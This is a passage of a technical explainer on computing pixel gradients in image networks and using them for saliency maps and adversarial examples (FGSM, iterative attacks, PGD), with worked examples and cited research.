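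Real image networks contain other kinds of layer, and each needs a rule for computing the adjoints of its inputs from those of its outputs. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) lists the rules for the three basic kinds.

In a convolutional layer, the adjoints pass back through another convolution, with the kernel (the small table of shared weights) flipped. For a row of pixels and the kernel (2, −1), the first two outputs are y₁ = 2x₁ − x₂ and y₂ = 2x₂ − x₃. The pixel x₂ enters y₁ with weight −1 and y₂ with weight 2, so its adjoint is −1 × adjoint(y₁) + 2 × adjoint(y₂), with the kernel's entries in reverse order. The gradient for a kernel weight is a separate sum over every position where the weight is used. TensorFlow code in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) calls one function for the input gradient and another for the kernel gradient, and passes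 both the same incoming adjoints. Training can skip the input-gradient call at the network's first layer.

**ReLU.** The adjoint passes through unchanged where the input was positive and becomes zero elsewhere.

A **max pooling** layer shrinks an image by keeping only the largest value in each small block. The whole adjoint goes to the largest value, and the others receive zero. For a block with values 0.1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2 and an adjoint of 4, the four inputs get 0, 4, 0 and 0. Average pooling would give each input 1.

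Many deep networks use **skip connections**, which add a block's input to its output, y = x + F(x). There are two routes from x to y, so the adjoint of x is the adjoint of y plus the term backpropagated through F. Even if every ReLU inside F is off, the derivative still reaches the layers below along the direct route.

**Patch embedding.** A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and multiplies each patch by the same matrix E to get a vector called a token. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, a 224 by 224 colour image gives 196 patches of 768 values. The backward pass multiplies each token's adjoint by Eᵀ and puts the resulting 768 derivatives at the patch's position in the image.

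**Attention.** A transformer exchanges information between tokens by attention. Put the tokens in the rows of a matrix X, and compute queries Q = XW_Q, keys K = XW_K and values V = XW_V. The score matrix is S = QKᵀ/√m, where m is the length of a query. A softmax on each row of S gives the attention weights A, and the output is O = AV. With a bar for the adjoint of a matrix, the rules for products give

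- V̄ = AᵀŌ and Ā = ŌVᵀ,
- S̄ᵢⱼ = Aᵢⱼ × (Āᵢⱼ − the sum of AᵢₗĀᵢₗ over all l), for the softmax,
- Q̄ = S̄K/√m and K̄ = S̄ᵀQ/√m,
- X̄ = Q̄W_Qᵀ + K̄W_Kᵀ + V̄W_Vᵀ.

A token affects the output both through the content that other tokens copy from it and through how strongly the tokens attend to one another. Because attention mixes all the tokens, a pixel's derivative can include effects that pass through distant parts of the image.

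**Preprocessing.** Most image models first subtract a fixed mean from each colour channel and divide by a fixed standard deviation, commonly 0.229 for red. The backward pass divides by the same number, which multiplies the red channel's adjoint by about 4.4. A program that differentiates with respect to the normalised values must also convert its perturbation budget, because a change of 0.01 in the normalised red value is a change of only 0.0023 in the pixel value. Resizing usually makes each new pixel a weighted average of old ones, and the backward pass uses the same weights to distribute the new pixel's adjoint among them. If the program halves an image's width and height by averaging blocks of four pixels, each original pixel receives a quarter of its block's adjoint. If it keeps only one pixel from each block, the other three receive zero.

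### The code

Software applies all these rules automatically. In PyTorch, the following lines compute the pixel gradient for ResNet-18, an image classifier with skip connections. `image` has shape 1 × 3 × 224 × 224 and values from 0 to 1, and `label` is the number of the chosen class.

```python
import torch
import torch.nn.functional as F
from torchvision.models import resnet18, ResNet18_Weights

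model = resnet18(weights=ResNet18_Weights.DEFAULT)
model.eval().requires_grad_(False)

mean = torch.tensor([0.485, 0.456, 0.406]).view(1, 3, 1, 1)
std = torch.tensor([0.229, 0.224, 0.225]).view(1, 3, 1, 1)

x = image.clone().requires_grad_(True)
loss = F.cross_entropy(model((x - mean) / std), label)
pixel_gradient, = torch.autograd.grad(loss, x)
```

`eval()` makes the network's normalisation layers use stored averages, so images in the same batch do not affect one another. `requires_grad_(False)` turns off the weight gradients, and `requires_grad_(True)` turns on derivatives with respect to the image. The code normalises the image after that call, so the derivatives are with respect to the original pixel values. The last line runs the backward pass and returns 150,528 derivatives in the shape of the image.

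Small mistakes are easy to miss here because the code runs anyway. A University of Toronto notebook sets `alexnet.requires_grad = False` to freeze the weights, but this only adds an unused attribute to the model. The pixel gradient is still correct, but an ordinary backward pass also computes the weight gradients. Batra (2023), in *Gradient wrt input for a simple model for adversarial attacks*, omits the normalisation and applies a loss function meant for log-probabilities to the logits, so the "loss" is minus the logit. This loss is −12.8 for a picture of a dog, although a cross-entropy cannot be negative. The gradient is a valid pixel gradient, but of the logit. Batra also resizes and crops the photograph before computing the gradient, so it applies to the cropped picture, not the original file.

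### Cost against finite differences

For 150,528 pixel values, one-sided finite differences take 150,529 forward passes, one for the original picture and one for each altered value. Backpropagation takes one forward and one backward pass.

Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* counts two gradients per layer in the backward pass of training, one for the weights and one for the layer's input. Each takes about as many operations as the layer's forward pass, so the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. When the weights are frozen, only the input gradients are needed, and the pixel gradient takes about as much computation as two forward passes, including the forward pass itself. This is about 75,000 times less than finite differences. If each forward pass takes 5 milliseconds and passes run one after another, the pixel gradient takes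 about 10 milliseconds and finite differences take about twelve and a half minutes.

The amount of computation that training saves by skipping the pixel gradient depends on the size of the first layer. Epoch AI's *backward forward FLOP ratio* includes a test network that connects all 150,528 pixel values to 4,096 hidden units. Nearly all of its 617 million weights are in the first layer, so skipping the pixel gradient roughly halves the backward pass. In a deep convolutional network, the first layer accounts for little of the computation, so the saving is slight. Nøkland tested a training method that computes a pixel gradient for every batch, uses it to alter the images and then trains on them. The extra forward and backward pass increased training time by roughly 70%.

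Finite differences are still a good way to check the gradient at a few pixels. The University of Edinburgh notes use the two-sided version, which moves the input up and down by the same amount and divides the difference in output by twice that amount.

### Saliency maps

Simonyan and colleagues used the pixel gradient to make a saliency map, an image that is brightest where a small change to a pixel would most affect the class score. In a linear classifier, the size of each weight shows how much the score depends on the corresponding pixel. Near a given image, the pixel gradient plays the same role for a deep network. To make the map, they took the absolute value of each derivative and kept the largest of the three colour values at each pixel.

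They expected the bright pixels to lie on the object, and tested this in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, where entrants had to draw a box around the object. They took the brightest 5% of pixels as samples of the object and the dimmest 30% as samples of the background, and a segmentation program used the colours of both to find the object's outline. None of their five guesses was correct for 46.4% of the test images, against 29.9% for the winner. That is a good result for a network trained only on class labels, without any boxes. But the result also depended on the segmentation program, because the map often covered only the most distinctive part of the object.

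A raw saliency map looks like scattered bright dots, denser on the object than elsewhere. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) shows one for a gazelle and says that it matches the regions a person would pick out only roughly at best. A few pixels have far larger derivatives than the rest, so the map can look almost entirely black unless one caps these values. The sign of a derivative is also hard to interpret. Brightening a ball's pixels can lower the score for "ball" if the ball is dark on a bright background, but raise it if the ball is white on a dark background.

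### Why the maps look noisy

One cause is that the derivatives change abruptly over tiny distances. Smilkov and colleagues moved an image in small steps towards a copy with faint random noise added. The two looked identical to a person, and the network classified every image between them correctly, yet the derivatives for a single pixel varied widely. A ReLU network is made of linear pieces, so its gradient jumps wherever a hidden unit switches on or off, as in the three-pixel network at 0.65.

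Their remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the maps computed from about 50 copies of the image, each with random noise added. The averaged maps look much cleaner, but they describe a slightly different function from the original model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the average of the signed gradients is the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the model, but the average of their absolute values is not the gradient of any smoothed model.

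The layers themselves also leave patterns in the gradient. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives an example with a 2 by 2 kernel that contains three 1s and one −1 and moves two pixels at a time. Each pixel is multiplied by only one entry of the kernel, so the gradient of the summed output repeats 1, 1, 1, −1 across the image, whatever the picture shows. *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) notes that with a 1 by 1 kernel and the same step, three-quarters of the inputs receive no gradient.

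Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency strikes back*, traced much of the fine-grained noise in a ResNet-50's gradients to max pooling. The noise rose sharply at each max-pooling layer, in both trained and untrained networks, and was much weaker with average pooling. After they filtered out the finest detail, the gradients still predicted the effect of small changes to the image almost as well as before.

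Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, argue that the noise reflects the network's actual behavior. They trained networks that differed only in how much the kink in the ReLU was rounded off. On several image datasets, networks with smoother ReLUs had pixel gradients with less fine detail. In their view, smoothing only the map hides sharp transitions in the network.

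The two findings are compatible. A pattern that appears before training cannot be something the network learned about gazelles, but it is a true property of the function the network computes. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still calls it uncertain whether the noise encodes real features of the model or only the limits of the method. That uncertainty concerns the gradient's use as an explanation. The raw gradient, noise included, is the correct derivative at that image, so an attacker can use it as it is to make slight changes to the pixels.

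### Sensitivity and contribution

A derivative measures how the output responds to a small change in a pixel, not how much the pixel contributed to the output. In the three-pixel network, the second pixel has the largest derivative in magnitude, −3, but setting it to zero raises the score by only 0.6. Setting the third pixel, whose derivative is 2, to zero lowers the score by 1.6 because its value was larger.

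For a linear score, the product of weight and pixel value is a reasonable measure of a pixel's contribution, so some methods multiply the gradient by the image. Smilkov and colleagues point out that if black is 0, the resulting map can never highlight a black ball on a white background, even if the classifier has recognised the ball.

The gradient can also be close to zero for a pixel that matters. The derivative of a softmax probability p with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p), which is only about 0.001 when p is 0.999. Small changes to the image then hardly affect the probability, although erasing the object would change it. Integrated Gradients is meant to avoid this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline, often a black image, to the image itself, and then multiplying each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline. The resulting attributions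 add up to the difference in output between the image and the baseline.

For the three-pixel network and a black baseline, both hidden sums stay positive along the path, so the gradient is constant. The attributions are −0.5, −0.6 and 1.6, which add up to the score of 0.5. Setting the first pixel to zero lowers the score from 0.5 to 0.4, although the pixel appears to count against class A because its attribution is negative. The score falls because the second hidden unit switches off before the pixel reaches zero.

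In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that this kind of failure is general. Their result covers methods whose attributions sum to the change in output from the baseline and which treat features separately when the model does, including the widely used Integrated Gradients and SHAP. For model classes as rich as ordinary neural networks, using these methods to answer questions such as whether raising a feature raises the output is, in general, no better than random guessing. The plain gradient is often more reliable for small changes to an image, but it can also fail for larger ones.

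Other tests check whether a map depends on the model at all. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) replaces a trained network's weights with random ones and compares the maps. The gradient of a linear score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is (w₁, w₂), so it has to change with the weights. A convincing picture is weak evidence that a method describes the network. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values during the backward pass, produces sharper pictures, but the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists it among the methods whose maps did not depend on the model's parameters or its training data.

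Even the plain gradient can point to the wrong place. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) uses pictures made of two blocks, only one of which contains the digit that determines the label. The gradients of ordinarily trained networks also highlighted the empty block, because other pictures in the dataset had their digit there. The network is sensitive to that position even when it is empty, so the gradient is accurate as a measure of sensitivity and misleading as an explanation. (Networks that have trained on adversarial images have sparser maps, for which Lunk, Garreau and Krasnopolsky (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, offer a theoretical explanation.)

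*A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) still considers gradient maps useful for quick inspection and debugging because they need only a few backward passes. For questions about larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend making the change and running the model again. In the three-pixel network, one such run shows what happens when the first pixel goes to zero.

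## Why the gradient gives the largest change for a given size

An attacker can use the gradient to decide how much to change each pixel. Of all perturbations no larger than ε, the one built from the gradient changes the output the most, to first order. "To first order" means that another perturbation of the same size may change the output more, but only by an amount proportional to ε². The total change is proportional to ε unless the gradient is zero, so this difference is negligible when ε is small enough.

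### The best step for each norm

Let f be the output to be increased, such as a logit, a difference between two logits or a loss, and let g be its pixel gradient at the image x. By Taylor's theorem,

f(x + δ) = f(x) + g·δ + remainder.

The dot product g·δ is the sum of gᵢδᵢ over all pixel values. If the slope of f changes smoothly, the remainder is at most a constant times ε². The attacker cannot change f(x), so the task is to make g·δ as large as possible while the norm of δ stays within ε. Hölder's inequality sets the limit:

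g·δ ≤ (Lq norm of g) × (Lp norm of δ), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

Mathematicians call the Lq norm the dual of the Lp norm. With 1/∞ counted as 0, L-infinity and L1 are duals of each other, and L2 is its own dual. To first order, then, a perturbation of size ε can add at most ε times the dual norm of the gradient. For each of the three norms, a simple step reaches this limit:

| Norm of the budget | Best step | First-order gain |
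|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | ε × sign(g) | ε × L1 norm of g |
| L2 | ε × g / (L2 norm of g) | ε × L2 norm of g |
| L1 | ε on the pixel value with the largest derivative, in the direction of its sign | ε × L-infinity norm of g |

Here sign(g) replaces each derivative with 1, −1 or 0. L-infinity limits each pixel's change separately, so each pixel moves by the full ε in the direction of its derivative, even if that derivative is tiny. L1 limits the total change across all pixels, and a given change counts the same on any pixel, so the whole change should go to the pixel whose derivative is largest in absolute value.

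Under L2, budget use grows with the square of the change. The first small change to a pixel uses almost none of the budget, so it is better to change many pixels. Moving pixel i slightly further adds a gain proportional to gᵢ and uses extra budget proportional to δᵢ. At the best step, the ratio of added gain to extra budget is the same for every pixel, since otherwise the attacker could gain by shifting budget from one pixel to another. The changes δᵢ are therefore proportional to the derivatives gᵢ.

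Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, give the three steps in this form, and Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, state the gain for every p from 1 to infinity. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) proves that the L-infinity and L2 steps fall short of the true maximum by at most an amount of order ε². If the linear prediction is wrong by at most Cε² for every perturbation within the budget, it can overestimate the change from the gradient's step by at most Cε² and underestimate the change from the best perturbation by at most Cε², so the best perturbation's change exceeds that of the gradient's step by at most 2Cε².

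If f is linear, the remainder is zero and the steps are optimal for any budget. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced the L-infinity step as the fast gradient sign method in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They noted that it is exact for logistic regression, a two-class classifier with a linear score. The loss is curved, but it always rises as the score for the correct class falls, so the perturbation that lowers that score most also raises the loss most.

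With more than two classes, it matters which output the attacker differentiates. In the earlier example with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the cross-entropy rises with the logits of both wrong classes, so a step along the loss's pixel gradient uses part of the budget to raise the third logit. Raising only the second logit relative to the first may change the answer sooner. *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries* (2018) makes the related point that the most effective attack would move towards the decision boundary, where two classes tie for the highest score, instead of just maximising the loss. The attacker can do this by using the gradient of the difference between those two classes' logits.

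### The three steps on the three-pixel network

For the image (0.5, 0.2, 0.8), the three-pixel network has the score s = 0.5 and the pixel gradient (−1, −3, 2). It outputs class A as long as s is positive, so an attacker tries to lower s by moving the image against the gradient.

With an L-infinity budget of 0.1, the first two pixels brighten by 0.1 and the third darkens by 0.1. The new image is (0.6, 0.3, 0.7). Its weighted sums are 0.7 and 0.8, so s = −0.1 and the answer is class B. The score drops by 0.6, which is 0.1 × (1 + 3 + 2). The prediction is exact here because both hidden units stay on.

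This perturbation has a Euclidean length of 0.1 × √3, or about 0.173, and its absolute changes add up to 0.3. The table compares it with an L2 step of the same length and an L1 step of the same total:

| Step | Perturbation | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | (0.1, 0.1, −0.1) | 0.1 | 0.173 | 0.3 | −0.10 |
| L2 | (0.046, 0.139, −0.093) | 0.139 | 0.173 | 0.278 | −0.15 |
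| L1 | (0, 0.3, 0) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.40 |

The L2 step lowers the score more than the sign step, but it changes the second pixel by 0.139, which exceeds an L-infinity budget of 0.1. The L1 step lowers the score much more and triples the largest change.

Each of the three pixels can move up or down by 0.1, which makes eight possible patterns, with scores of −0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.1. Only the pattern taken from the gradient changes the class, so a guess would probably have failed.

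The same formula gives the size of the smallest perturbation that brings the score to zero. Dividing 0.5 by the dual norm of the gradient gives 0.5 / 6 = 0.083 under L-infinity, 0.5 / 3.74 = 0.134 under L2 and 0.5 / 3 = 0.167 under L1.

### The gradient against a random direction

Suppose the attacker instead picks a random direction u, a vector of length 1 in d dimensions, with all directions equally likely. The step εu changes the output by about ε(g·u). The squares of u's entries add up to 1, so by symmetry each averages 1/d, and the product of two different entries averages zero. The average of (g·u)² is therefore the squared length of g divided by d. The typical (root mean square) effect of a random direction is thus 1/√d of the gradient's effect, or 1/388 for an image of 150,528 values. Half of random directions move the output the wrong way, and only about one in 19,000 achieves at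 least 1% of the gradient's effect.

Random changes to the pixels have so little effect because some raise the output and others lower it, so they cancel out. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the expected dot product between zero-mean noise and any fixed vector is zero. A step along the gradient changes every pixel in the direction that raises the output, so the effects add up.

A random pattern of +ε and −ε has a typical effect of ε times the L2 norm of the gradient, while the sign step has an effect of ε times the L1 norm. In the three-pixel network these are 0.37 and 0.6, so the random pattern typically has more than half the effect of the sign step. For the 150,528 values of a real image, the sign step's effect is again 388 times as large if all the derivatives have the same magnitude, and about 310 times as large if they follow a bell curve. The ratio is smaller if a few pixels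 dominate the gradient.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that, for a linear classifier with d input dimensions, a perturbation in a random direction must be about √d times as long as the shortest one to reach the decision boundary. The result also holds for non-linear classifiers if the boundary curves little enough. If the attacker can choose the best direction within a random subspace of m dimensions, the factor falls to about √(d/m). When m is 1% of d, the perturbation needs to be only about ten times as long as the shortest one, so even a poor approximation of the best direction can be useful.

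Fawzi and colleagues tested the formula on four combinations of network and dataset, with 1,000 images for each. The average measured distance was within 10% of the prediction, even for subspaces with a hundredth of the dimensions. This strongly supports the formula, but the results table does not include single random directions. For those, they show one picture of a cauliflower that a network misclassifies as an artichoke, with clearly visible random noise needed to cause the error.

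Szegedy and colleagues compared noise with optimised perturbations on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with 784 pixel values from 0 to 1. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet 51% still received the correct label. Optimised perturbations with a root mean square change of about 0.06 per pixel reduced the targeted model's accuracy to 0%.

Noise with a standard deviation of 1 is far too large for a linear approximation, so a comparison at equal size is a better test. On three small networks with error rates of 2.0 to 2.1% on clean test images, noise of 0.06 gave error rates of 2.2 to 2.6%, while optimised perturbations of about that size raised the error rate to 100%. But Szegedy and colleagues found these perturbations with an iterative optimiser, so some of the advantage may come from following the gradient as it changes between steps.

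Pictures of decision boundaries lead to a similar conclusion. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) reports that in most random cross-sections, the boundary lies relatively far from a typical image. But the gradient's direction is not the only effective one. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched for the nearest boundary point around each of 100 photographs, then for the nearest one in a direction at right angles to the first, and so on for 50 directions. The distance grew only slowly. With ten classes and perfectly linear logits, the search would run out after nine directions (apart from effects of the pixel range), because only nine logits compete with the correct one. Most of the 50 directions must therefore come from the network's non-linearity.

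### How far the linear approximation holds

In the three-pixel network, the sign step initially lowers the score by 6 per unit of ε. The first weighted sum is 0.9 − 2ε, so its hidden unit switches off when ε passes 0.45, and the rate falls to 4. At ε = 0.5 the score is −2.4, instead of the −2.5 predicted from the initial rate.

The sign step is still the best L-infinity step at that size, because the new gradient, (−2, −1, 1), has the same signs as the old one. With an L1 budget of 0.6, however, the first-order rule no longer gives the best step. It puts the whole change on the second pixel, which gives s = −1.0, while adding 0.5 to the second pixel and 0.1 to the first gives −1.1.

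For a smooth function, the next term in the Taylor expansion is ½δᵀHδ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to pairs of pixels. Its eigenvalues measure the function's curvature along a set of perpendicular directions. If δ has L2 length at most ε, this term is at most ½ε² times the largest eigenvalue in absolute value. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) derives this bound. If the gradient has length 1 and the largest eigenvalue is 10, a step of length 0.01 along the gradient has a first-order effect of 0.01 and a second-order effect of at most 0.0005. For a step of length 0.2, the first-order effect is 0.2 and the second-order effect can be just as large.

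Curvature can also help the attacker. The logits are linear in the pixels as long as no ReLU switches on or off. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the logits, so the loss then rises at least as much as the linear prediction. In the three-pixel network, the linear prediction for a sign step of 0.1 is a rise of 0.227 in the loss for class A. The actual rise is 0.270, from 0.474 to 0.744.

In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) measured curvature across such switches by computing the gradient at two points a small but finite distance apart and dividing the difference by the distance. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs with 3,072 values each, only a few directions had strong curvature, and the gradient partly lined up with the strongest one. The cosine of the angle between them averaged 0.43, compared with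 about 0.02 for two random directions.

Their formulas show that positive curvature along the gradient reduces the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the class. Suppose the gradient has length 1 and the loss must rise by 1 before the class changes. Without curvature, the attacker needs a perturbation of length 1. With a curvature of 4 along the gradient, a length of 0.5 is enough, since 0.5 + ½ × 4 × 0.5² = 1.

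In the same study, one sign step with a realistic L-infinity budget of 4/255 reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy to 38.0%. Twenty smaller steps within the same budget, with the gradient recomputed each time, reduced it to 0.2%. After the researchers briefly trained the network further on adversarial images, its loss curved much less, and its accuracy was 61.0% after one step and 56.9% after twenty. The original gradient is therefore a good guide over this distance for the flatter network but a mediocre one for the ordinary network.

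The approximation may be worst in the directions that matter to an attacker. Paiton and colleagues found that the decision boundary curved more within subspaces spanned by adversarial directions than within random subspaces.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues are more optimistic about the linear approximation. They acknowledge that higher-order terms could dominate for a finite perturbation, but conclude from their experiments that the first-order term dominates in practice. Their main evidence is that a network's average gradient norm closely tracks its vulnerability. This is consistent with the ResNet-18 results, because gradient size can predict which networks are easy to attack even if a single step does much less damage than is possible.

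*Hessian-based Analysis* reports that steps using second derivatives looked good on MNIST but were mostly weaker than gradient steps on CIFAR-10. One suggested cause is numerical problems, because the Hessian of the loss has a rank of at most ten there. If the logits are locally linear, all the curvature of the loss comes from the softmax, which has only ten inputs. Recomputing the gradient after a short step avoids the Hessian.

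### The choice of norm

The best perturbation depends on the norm used to measure its size. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues compare norms by fixing the typical change per pixel value, so the size allowed under the Lp norm grows as d to the power 1/p, where d is the number of pixel values. For a 224 by 224 colour image and a typical change of 0.01, the L1 limit is about 1,505. If every derivative has the same magnitude, the best L1, L2 and L-infinity steps increase the loss equally, to first order. Otherwise, the L1 step increases it the most and the L-infinity step the least.

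Norms are also only a rough guide to visibility. An L1 step, for example, may alter a single pixel so much that it stands out as a coloured dot. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues treat finding a norm that accurately reflects human perception as a project of its own. The claim about the gradient therefore concerns the numerical size of a change, not whether a person would notice it.

### The pixel range and rounding

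The formulas also ignore the limits on pixel values. A pixel value can rise by at most 1, so an attacker could not use the whole L1 budget of 1,505 on one pixel.

Under L-infinity, clipping pixels to their valid range still gives the largest change in the linear approximation. A pixel at 0.95 that should rise by 0.1 stops at 1, and the others are unaffected because each pixel has its own budget. Under L2 and L1, clipping leaves part of the shared budget unused. *SparseFool* (2018) notes that a clipped image may no longer reach the linear approximation of the decision boundary. Its algorithm then excludes the pixels that have reached their limit and continues with the rest. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (2017) includes the pixel range as a constraint in the linear problem from the start.

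Croce and Hein work out the best L1 step under this constraint. The attacker ranks the pixels by the magnitude of their derivatives and pushes each in turn to the end of its range until the budget runs out. In the three-pixel network with an L1 budget of 1, the second pixel can rise only by 0.8, so the attacker uses the remaining 0.2 to darken the third. A common L1 budget for a CIFAR-10 image is 12. If the pixel values were random, each could move 0.5 on average in the required direction, so the step would change roughly 24 values. Croce and Hein's exact calculation gives slightly more.

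Rounding to 8 bits matters mainly for the smallest perturbations. It leaves a sign step of exactly 1/255 unchanged if the original picture was also in 8 bits. But an L2 step of 0.39 on a 224 by 224 colour image changes each value by about a quarter of an 8-bit step on average. If the derivatives follow a bell curve, rounding removes all but about 5% of these changes. *Walking on the Edge* (2019) reports that rounding makes almost no difference to large perturbations. It has more effect on attacks that stop just past the decision boundary, because it sometimes moves the image back to its original class.

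### Change and computation

A step along the gradient has the largest effect for a given amount of change, however the gradient is computed. Finite differences would produce practically the same perturbation as backpropagation, but with far more computation.

An attack that uses the perturbation budget more efficiently can require more computation. In the ResNet-18 experiment, a single sign step needed one gradient and the stronger attack needed twenty. The stronger attack made much better use of the same budget on the ordinary network, but on the flatter one it reduced accuracy by only about four percentage points more than the single step.

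For L1, the step that gives the largest change for its size alters only one pixel value, which is slow if many values have to change. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) describes an attack that changes several of the values with the largest derivatives at once. According to the linear approximation, each step then gives slightly less change for its size, but the attack needs fewer gradients. Croce and Hein's method begins by changing a fifth of all the values and changes fewer as it proceeds.

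The choice of optimiser can affect speed without affecting the size of the final perturbation. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) compared plain gradient descent, gradient descent with momentum, and Adam, which adapts its step size for each pixel. All three produced solutions of the same quality, but Adam found adversarial images fastest, so the researchers used it almost exclusively.

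## Algorithms that turn the pixel gradient into an adversarial image

One step along the gradient is the best small change only as far as the linear approximation holds, so most algorithms for making adversarial images compute the gradient again at new points. They differ in what they optimise. Fixed-budget attacks maximise the loss within a perturbation budget ε, while minimum-distance attacks minimise the size of the perturbation needed to change the model's answer.

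### L-BFGS

The first method, which Szegedy and colleagues published in 2013, was a targeted minimum-distance attack. For an image x and a target class t, the problem is to

minimise the L2 norm of δ, so that the model's answer for x + δ is t and every pixel value stays between 0 and 1.

The condition on the answer is a problem for gradient methods. A predicted label jumps from one class to another, so its derivative is zero or undefined everywhere. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced the condition with a penalty:

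minimise c × (size of δ) + loss(x + δ, t), with every pixel value between 0 and 1.

The constant c sets the price of changing the image. If it is too high, the optimiser barely moves and the answer stays the same. If it is too low, the answer changes but the perturbation is larger than necessary. The program therefore solves the problem for several values of c. (Szegedy and colleagues describe this as a search for the smallest c that works, but with c multiplying the size of δ, the largest one that works gives the closest image.)

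They solved each problem with a version of L-BFGS that keeps the variables within set limits. L-BFGS is an optimiser that estimates curvature from the gradients at its most recent steps. Each iteration takes at least one backward pass, and each new value of c requires another run. For example, trying ten values of c with 50 iterations each would take at least 500 backward passes for one image.

The method succeeded on every image they tried. Their figure for AlexNet shows photographs that the network classified correctly, next to nearly identical copies that it classified as "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 randomly chosen examples was 0.0065, or about 1.7 of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image. Because a neural network's loss is not convex, L-BFGS may miss the closest adversarial image, so these distortions are upper limits on the smallest that would work.

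### The fast gradient sign method

L-BFGS was too slow for experiments that need a fresh adversarial image for every training picture. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues needs only one backward pass:

x′ = x + ε × sign(pixel gradient of loss(x, y)).

This step is optimal under an L-infinity constraint if the loss is linear. For a targeted attack, one computes the loss for the target class and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

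On MNIST with ε = 0.25, the method made a softmax classifier without hidden layers misclassify 99.9% of the altered digits. A maxout network, in which each hidden unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums, misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Changing each pixel by 0.25 would be very visible in a photograph, but MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and Goodfellow and colleagues point out that people can still read the digits.

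Their best-known example uses a much smaller change, ε = 0.007, to alter how GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, labels a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet rescales its input, and on the new scale 0.007 corresponds to the smallest step of an 8-bit image.

A single step is much less reliable on large photographs than these results suggest. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reports that it caused errors on about 63% to 69% of ImageNet pictures for budgets from 2 to 32 levels of the 8-bit scale. Making the budget sixteen times as large made little difference, as expected if the original gradient is inaccurate far from the image. Targeted attacks succeed even less often. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner tried the method on Inception v3, another ImageNet classifier, and it reached a randomly chosen target class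 for only 2% of images, even though they searched for the best ε each time.

### Many small steps

The obvious fix is to take a shorter step, recompute the gradient at the new image, and repeat. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) introduced this as the basic iterative method. After each step of size α, the program clips every pixel to within ε of its original value and to the valid range. Each step requires one backward pass.

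They also proposed a targeted version that aims for the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. An untargeted attack on ImageNet can succeed just by making the network confuse two similar classes. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, gives the example of Siberian huskies and Alaskan malamutes, which are easy to confuse with fairly harmless results. The least likely class is usually very different from the true one, such as an aeroplane for a picture of a dog. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, iterating towards this class made the network misclassify more than 99% of the images.

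The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that in experiments by Kurakin and colleagues, one-step perturbations still worked after a camera photographed the altered picture, but iterated ones did not. A plausible reason is that an iterated perturbation depends more on exact pixel values, which a camera changes.

### Projected gradient descent

The basic iterative method always starts from the original image, so it explores only one path. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started from random points within the budget and repeated the search several times. Their method is called projected gradient descent, or PGD, although it climbs the loss in an untargeted attack. In pseudocode:

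```
best = x
for each random start:
    z = project(x + random values between -eps and eps)
    for each step:
        g = pixel gradient of loss(z, y)
        z = project(z + alpha * sign(g))
        if loss(z, y) > loss(best, y):
            best = z
return best
```

The function `project` returns the allowed image closest to its argument. Under L-infinity, it clips each pixel value separately, as the basic iterative method does. If a pixel starts at 0.50 with a budget of 0.03, a proposed value of 0.54 becomes 0.53. Under L2, projection onto the budget shortens the whole perturbation without changing its direction. With a budget of 0.05, the perturbation (0.06, 0.08), whose length is 0.1, becomes (0.03, 0.04). An L2 attack also takes the L2 step instead of the sign step.

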